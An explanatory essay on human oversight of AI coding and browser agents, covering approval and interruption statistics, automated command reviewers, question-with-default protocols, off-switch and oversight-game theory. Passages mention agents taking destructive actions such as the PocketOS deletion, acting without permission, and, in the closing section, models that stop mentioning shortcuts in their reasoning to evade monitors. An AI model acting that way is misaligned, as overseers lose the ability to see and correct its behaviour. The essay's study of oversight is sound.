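Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions but interrupt it more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Across a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

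Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action beforehand to watching and stepping in. The surveys support the idea that people watch. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched and intervened when necessary, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents interrupted or redirected their agents. But the trend has other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users were partly just using the default settings. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

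People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic did not measure how many dangerous actions people stopped in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. That is longer than the half hour for which Bainbridge thought people could effectively monitor a quiet source.

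The agent does some of this work itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before acting. Another Claude model sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. An agent that is confidently wrong will not ask, just as the CoinRun agent seldom asked for help when it passed the coin.

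### Taking over a web browser

Guo and colleagues studied what people do when they can take control from an agent at any time. Twenty participants each carried out 20 tasks with CowPilot, ten set by the researchers and ten of their own, such as comparing prices or drafting a post. People took 21.6% of the steps in the set tasks and 16.1% in their own. These shares are rough, since the paper also reports totals of 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, which would make the human share 35%.

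People took over from the agent for three main reasons. Some corrected a mistake or stopped the agent from repeating itself. Others saw the agent go against a preference, often one they had not mentioned until then. The rest stepped in because a menu or page was too complicated for the agent.

The researchers counted a takeover as handed back if the agent took at least one more action afterwards. They report the rate of handback only as low, medium or high for each of four styles of user:

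| Style | How often they step in | When | Handback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | – | – |
| Takeover | Infrequently | Late in the task | Low |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Medium |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | High |

The takeover style is close to a one-way handoff, while the collaborative style is intermittent control in short bursts. So the same software can produce either structure, depending on who uses it. The researchers chose to divide the 20 people into four groups, which average only five members each, so other studies may find different styles. But Wu and colleagues found a compatible pattern in coding, where differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents and differences between activities explained 2%.

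Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the person would step in. The best model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as always predicting no intervention, because people stepped in at only 37 of the 251 test steps. The figures imply that the model predicted 16 interventions, of which 8 were correct, and missed 29. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and time to reason, caught 21 but raised about 74 false alarms. The paper's headline improvement of more than 60 percentage points is over untrained versions of the same models, which did far worse than always predicting no intervention.

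Users nevertheless liked an agent that asked only when the model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated CowPilot, but only four of them had used both, and nobody compared the two at the same time. Since the model misses most interventions, people may have liked the agent mainly because it interrupted them less. The model also predicts when users will step in, which isn't necessarily when stepping in would help. If users habitually overlook dangerous actions, a model trained on their behavior will learn not to ask about those actions.

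### Which decisions to leave to people

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that an automated reviewer is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment people let through 86%, nearly eight times as many. The harm also depends on how many dangerous commands agents attempt, so the reviewer's advantage would disappear if its convenience led people to run agents so much more that the agents attempted eight times as many. Some increase is likely. Nuro, for example, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight.

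The comparison also depends on how carefully the person checks. Anthropic writes that the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. To beat it on the 52 real cases, a person would have to catch more than 83% of them. The surveys suggest that few people stay that careful through dozens of prompts a day, but an engineer might if she sees only two a week, both about a database she runs.

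Anthropic argues on similar grounds against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the independent surveys also give little reason to expect such a rule to offer much protection. Anthropic instead proposes making sure that people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, but there is less evidence that people intervene in time than that they approve actions without reading them.

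People seem best placed to answer questions about what they want, and the reviewer makes most of its mistakes on those questions. "Did you mean to delete the customers' data?" is easier to answer well than a request to approve a line of code containing a volume ID. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Claude Code's rules let a user require approval for one dangerous tool and leave the rest to the reviewer. Nobody has yet tested whether people read such rare prompts properly. Yan's participants still approved most of what they should have questioned, even though they had asked to be consulted.

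## Delay, irreversible actions and missing information

A user who has gone to lunch may take an hour to answer an agent's question. In the meantime, the agent can wait, continue with work it can undo, act on a default it announced beforehand, or end the task.

Waiting is best when delay would do little harm and a mistake would be permanent, as with the PocketOS deletion. However, the agent may never get an answer, or it may hold something other people need while it waits, such as a locked file.

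Carrying on with reversible work makes better use of the time. A coding agent can write its repair in a separate copy of the program and test it there while the user decides. If an hour of this work has an 80% chance of fitting the user's answer, the agent saves 48 minutes on average. But the agent has to know which steps it can undo, and this can depend on how it carries them out, as the way the PocketOS agent reached the delete command showed.

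### Questions with a deadline and a default

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a standard format for messages between people and agents who share work. One kind of message, called a whisper, puts a narrow question to a person in the middle of a task. It lists the permitted answers, sets a deadline and states which answer the agent will assume if nobody replies.

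In one example, a company's question-answering bot doesn't know whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. It asks the human resources team to choose "yes", "no" or "case by case" by 5 p.m. If nobody answers, it uses "case by case", which is a good default because it doesn't commit the company to anything. Suppose "yes" is right 90% of the time, a wrong "yes" carries a penalty of 50, and referring the employee to a person always carries a penalty of 2. A default of "yes" then has an average penalty of 5, so the referral is better even though "yes" is usually correct.

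The bot in the example also doesn't treat silence as consent. It adds an answer to its knowledge base only if somebody gave one, so a missed deadline doesn't become company policy. But when an employee in the example taps "yes" within thirty seconds, the bot quotes that answer as policy from then on. If people answer these questions as carelessly as many approve commands, one wrong answer could mislead every later employee who asks.

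Somebody also has to choose the deadline. Suppose the default is wrong 10% of the time and a wrong default does 100 units of harm, so a correct answer prevents 10 units on average. If the chance of a reply in the next minute is 5%, waiting another minute prevents 0.5 units on average, and the agent should wait if a minute's delay does less harm than that. A deadline makes sense because these numbers change over time. If they stayed constant, the agent should wait either indefinitely or not at all. But replies become less likely when the office closes, and delay does more harm when somebody will need the result soon.

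CHAP shows how to write a question with a default. It is a draft with two working implementations, and Shahid and colleagues list trials in real organisations as future work, so it does not show whether people answer such questions well.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping partway through a task can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting, even when stopping seems the most cautious choice. If a program stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some customers may be in both and others in neither. Programmers guard against this with transactions, which either finish completely or undo themselves. The equivalent for an automated car is the minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a controlled stop if its driver doesn't respond.

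CHAP includes commands to pause, resume and roll back a task. A rollback adds a correction to the log and leaves the earlier entries in place. This helps an investigator, but a rollback can't recall an email that the agent has sent.

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state, so designers have to work out what it would be at each stage of a task. It also has no rule for what a system should do when nobody is there to press the button.

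Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A similar rule in Austin would have required a second person to answer "No" before the Waymo could pass the school bus.

None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

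### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

Most theory of machine learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, so the agent may try everything and see what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. Their agent tries to maximise a product:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T

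Here m₁ is the chance of getting through the first step without catastrophe, m₂ is the chance of getting through the second step without catastrophe if the first went well, and so on for T steps. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

Average performance, the usual measure of success, hides this danger. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if each mistake carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the agent has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing without one.

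At each step the agent sees its situation and either acts or asks an overseer, whom Plaut and colleagues call the mentor. If asked, the mentor shows the agent what to do in that situation, and the agent does it. The agent never learns how likely its own actions were to cause a disaster, because in real life people observe only whether one happened. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

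The first theorem shows that if the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps as the task gets longer, there are worlds in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides all possible situations into many small sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next.

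Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, where the agent can only guess between the two actions. A wrong guess adds at most 0.005% to the risk, and half that on average. But the agent guesses wrong in at least 45% of steps, or 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The proof works only if there are far more sections than questions but far fewer sections than steps, because with too many sections each wrong guess would add too little risk to matter.

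### Why a predictable mentor makes safety possible

The second theorem gives a more hopeful result if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. For example, a mentor might brake whenever the car ahead is closer than a certain distance. Each answer from the mentor then narrows down that distance, which helps the agent in situations it has never asked about. For some families, including this one, the proof also requires that situations arrive with some randomness.

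The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each rule the mentor might be following. The agent occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, and the algorithm lowers the weight of the rules that predicted the wrong action, so the agent makes few mistakes. The second part has the agent ask for help whenever the situation is too far from every case in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Any mistake the agent makes is therefore in a situation close to one where the mentor took the same action, so the added risk is small.

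The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times the maximum risk that one mistake can add. For a longer task, the algorithm sets a stricter limit on distance. The risk from each mistake then shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows, so regret approaches zero. The share of steps at which the agent asks also approaches zero.

The share of steps at which the agent asks for help can fall towards zero extremely slowly. If a single number describes each situation, the formulas suggest about 100 mistakes in a million steps, each adding about 0.01% to the risk, and a question at about 10% of steps. (These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.) If each situation takes ten numbers to describe, the agent may ask at 72% of steps, and it would need about 10⁴² steps to bring this down to 10%. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need much less help, but the theorem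 doesn't guarantee that an agent will become independent within any practical time.

It also requires three things of the mentor:

- The answer must arrive within the same step, before the agent acts. If the agent can pause, a step may last an hour, so the model fits a paused software task much better than a moving car.
- The mentor's behaviour must not change, whereas people tire. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer of the dangerous commands that appeared after 50 or more prompts.
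- The mentor must be worth copying, because the agent's safety approaches the mentor's and not perfection. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

Similar situations must also call for similar actions, an assumption that CoinRun showed can fail when the agent doesn't represent the feature that matters.

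### Errors that close off the future

The 2024 model judges the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it ignores any opportunities the agent loses through an early error. The 2025 extension, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which by asking a mentor, but if it finds out by trying one, it can't switch afterwards.

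Some earlier theories would count an agent in Hell as a success, because their only criterion is whether it does as well as possible from where it is, and in Hell every action is equally bad. The extension compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting point. It proves that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and nobody ever resetting the agent.

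This result is stronger than avoiding disaster, since an agent could avoid many disasters by doing nothing useful. The proof still uses the same kind of algorithm. The agent never sees how risky its actions are, so its behaviour can't depend on which outcomes count as catastrophes. Its guarantee therefore covers every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions, including definitions based on the chance of ending up in particular situations. The extension uses definitions of this last kind to show that the agent reaches good situations nearly as often as the mentor does.

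### When an agent has reason to wait

These theorems concern an agent that follows a fixed procedure for asking. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether an agent that works out for itself which action is best would choose to let a person stop it. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states the premise behind this approach, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

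If switching off is worth 0, then

advantage of waiting = expected value if the person decides − the larger of 0 and the expected value of acting at once

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, or 4 more, because the person allows the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it does strictly better if it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

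But people make mistakes. If the person in this example decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 from acting at once only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9, and waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time. So the robot has a reason to wait only if it is less reliable than the person. Sometimes it shouldn't wait at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

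An overseer who approves everything adds nothing in this model, because waiting for approval has the same result as acting at once. Any drawback to asking, such as a delay, would give the robot a reason not to ask.

### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) remove this assumption and find that an agent's best choice may be to act without waiting for the person, even if that person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

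In their example, an agent helps a person delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of the two versions, each equally likely, and only the agent knows which. The table gives the value of running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

| Person's system | Legacy code, made for 1.0 | Modern code, made for 2.0 |
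|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks "Shall I run this?" without saying which code it has. A person with version 1.0 refuses, because agreeing would be worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because agreeing is worth 2 on average. The average across both versions is 1.

The best policy is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and will refuse if they have version 1.0 and agree if they have version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. The person is better off on average, but the agent acts without permission half the time.

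The policy is best only because legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0. If the loss from that failure were greater than 3, the agent should no longer run legacy code without asking. An agent that underestimates this loss will therefore skip the question when it most needs to ask. The PocketOS agent similarly treated a catastrophic deletion as a small step in a repair.

If the agent could also tell the person which code it has, the person would always choose correctly, the average would rise to 2, and always asking would be one of the best policies. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is one of the best policies whenever the agent can pass on everything it has observed. More broadly, if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone.

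Passing on only part of the information is less reliable. In some constructed games, allowing one extra message changes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting. Telling the person more can also make the agent wait less. In a version with three operating systems, when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the agent always asks. When the person knows the full number, the agent does best to run one kind of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33.

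These results assume that the person draws the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues also consider people who ignore what a request implies, which experiments suggest is common. Giving these people better information can make the outcome worse, so even an agent that shares their goals could have a reason to keep them less informed.

The model covers a single decision and assumes that asking carries no penalty, and nobody knows how often such cases occur in practice. Still, it gives a reason to include the decisive facts in the request. An overseer who is asked only "Shall I delete this volume?" has to guess what is on it, and could judge the request better if the agent also said what it knows and doesn't know about the volume.

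### Learning when to ask and when to trust

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the problem to many steps and let both sides learn. At each step the agent decides whether to act or ask, and the overseer decides at the same time whether to trust the agent or check its action. The overseer can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the overseer checks in the same step. If the agent asks but the overseer isn't checking, the action goes ahead as if the overseer had approved it.

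In their main version, both sides receive the same score:

score at each step = −(penalty if the action is unsafe) − (cost if the agent asks) − (cost if the overseer checks)

If an agent and its overseer have identical scores and the agent does better by acting than by asking in some situation, then by definition the overseer does no worse when the agent acts. A proof extends this result to some games in which their scores differ, provided that both sides' incentives follow a common quantity and the overseer gains nothing from being asked more often.

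If the scores differ in other ways, the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose each side's score can differ from a common score by up to κ per step, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. The overseer could then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking, which is 40 if κ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. In one of the paper's experiments, the penalty was 0.1 for asking a question and 50 for an unsafe action. A mismatch per step equal to the penalty for one question could therefore allow a loss almost as large as the penalty for an unsafe action.

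That experiment used a grid where lava had appeared across the agent's usual routes after its training. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so its corrections were random safe moves. Unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero as the two sides learned, and by the end each intervened at 28% of steps. An overseer that knows less than the agent about the task can therefore still be useful if it knows more about the danger.

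The main experiment had 144 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools. In one, a user asks it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. After training on 114 scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe steps in the other 30. The overseer checked 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

However, both players were language models, and the researchers wrote the scenarios so that a question and a check at the same step always prevented harm. The overseer was therefore never late or mistaken. The result shows that two models can learn to coordinate their attention, but a person might still miss the danger, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

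The scenarios also score a halted task lower than a completed one. In one, where an agent gives guests access to a smart lock, completing the task scores 30 and halting it scores 6. Overman and Bayati prove a limit on how much oversight can reduce performance, but the limit applies to shutdown only when shutting down is nearly as good as continuing.

### When the overseer reads a misleading account

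The overseer in this game can't intervene unless the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible. An overseer who reads the agent's reasoning could notice a problem that the agent hadn't raised, but that reasoning can become less informative without anyone intending it.

Suppose developers penalise a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. An overseer who reads the reasoning would see fewer mentions of shortcuts either way, and could easily conclude that the model's behaviour had improved when it had only stopped mentioning them.

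A monitor that checks files, commands or sensor readings can still flag a shortcut that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention, but a handoff that the agent starts depends on the agent reporting its situation honestly.
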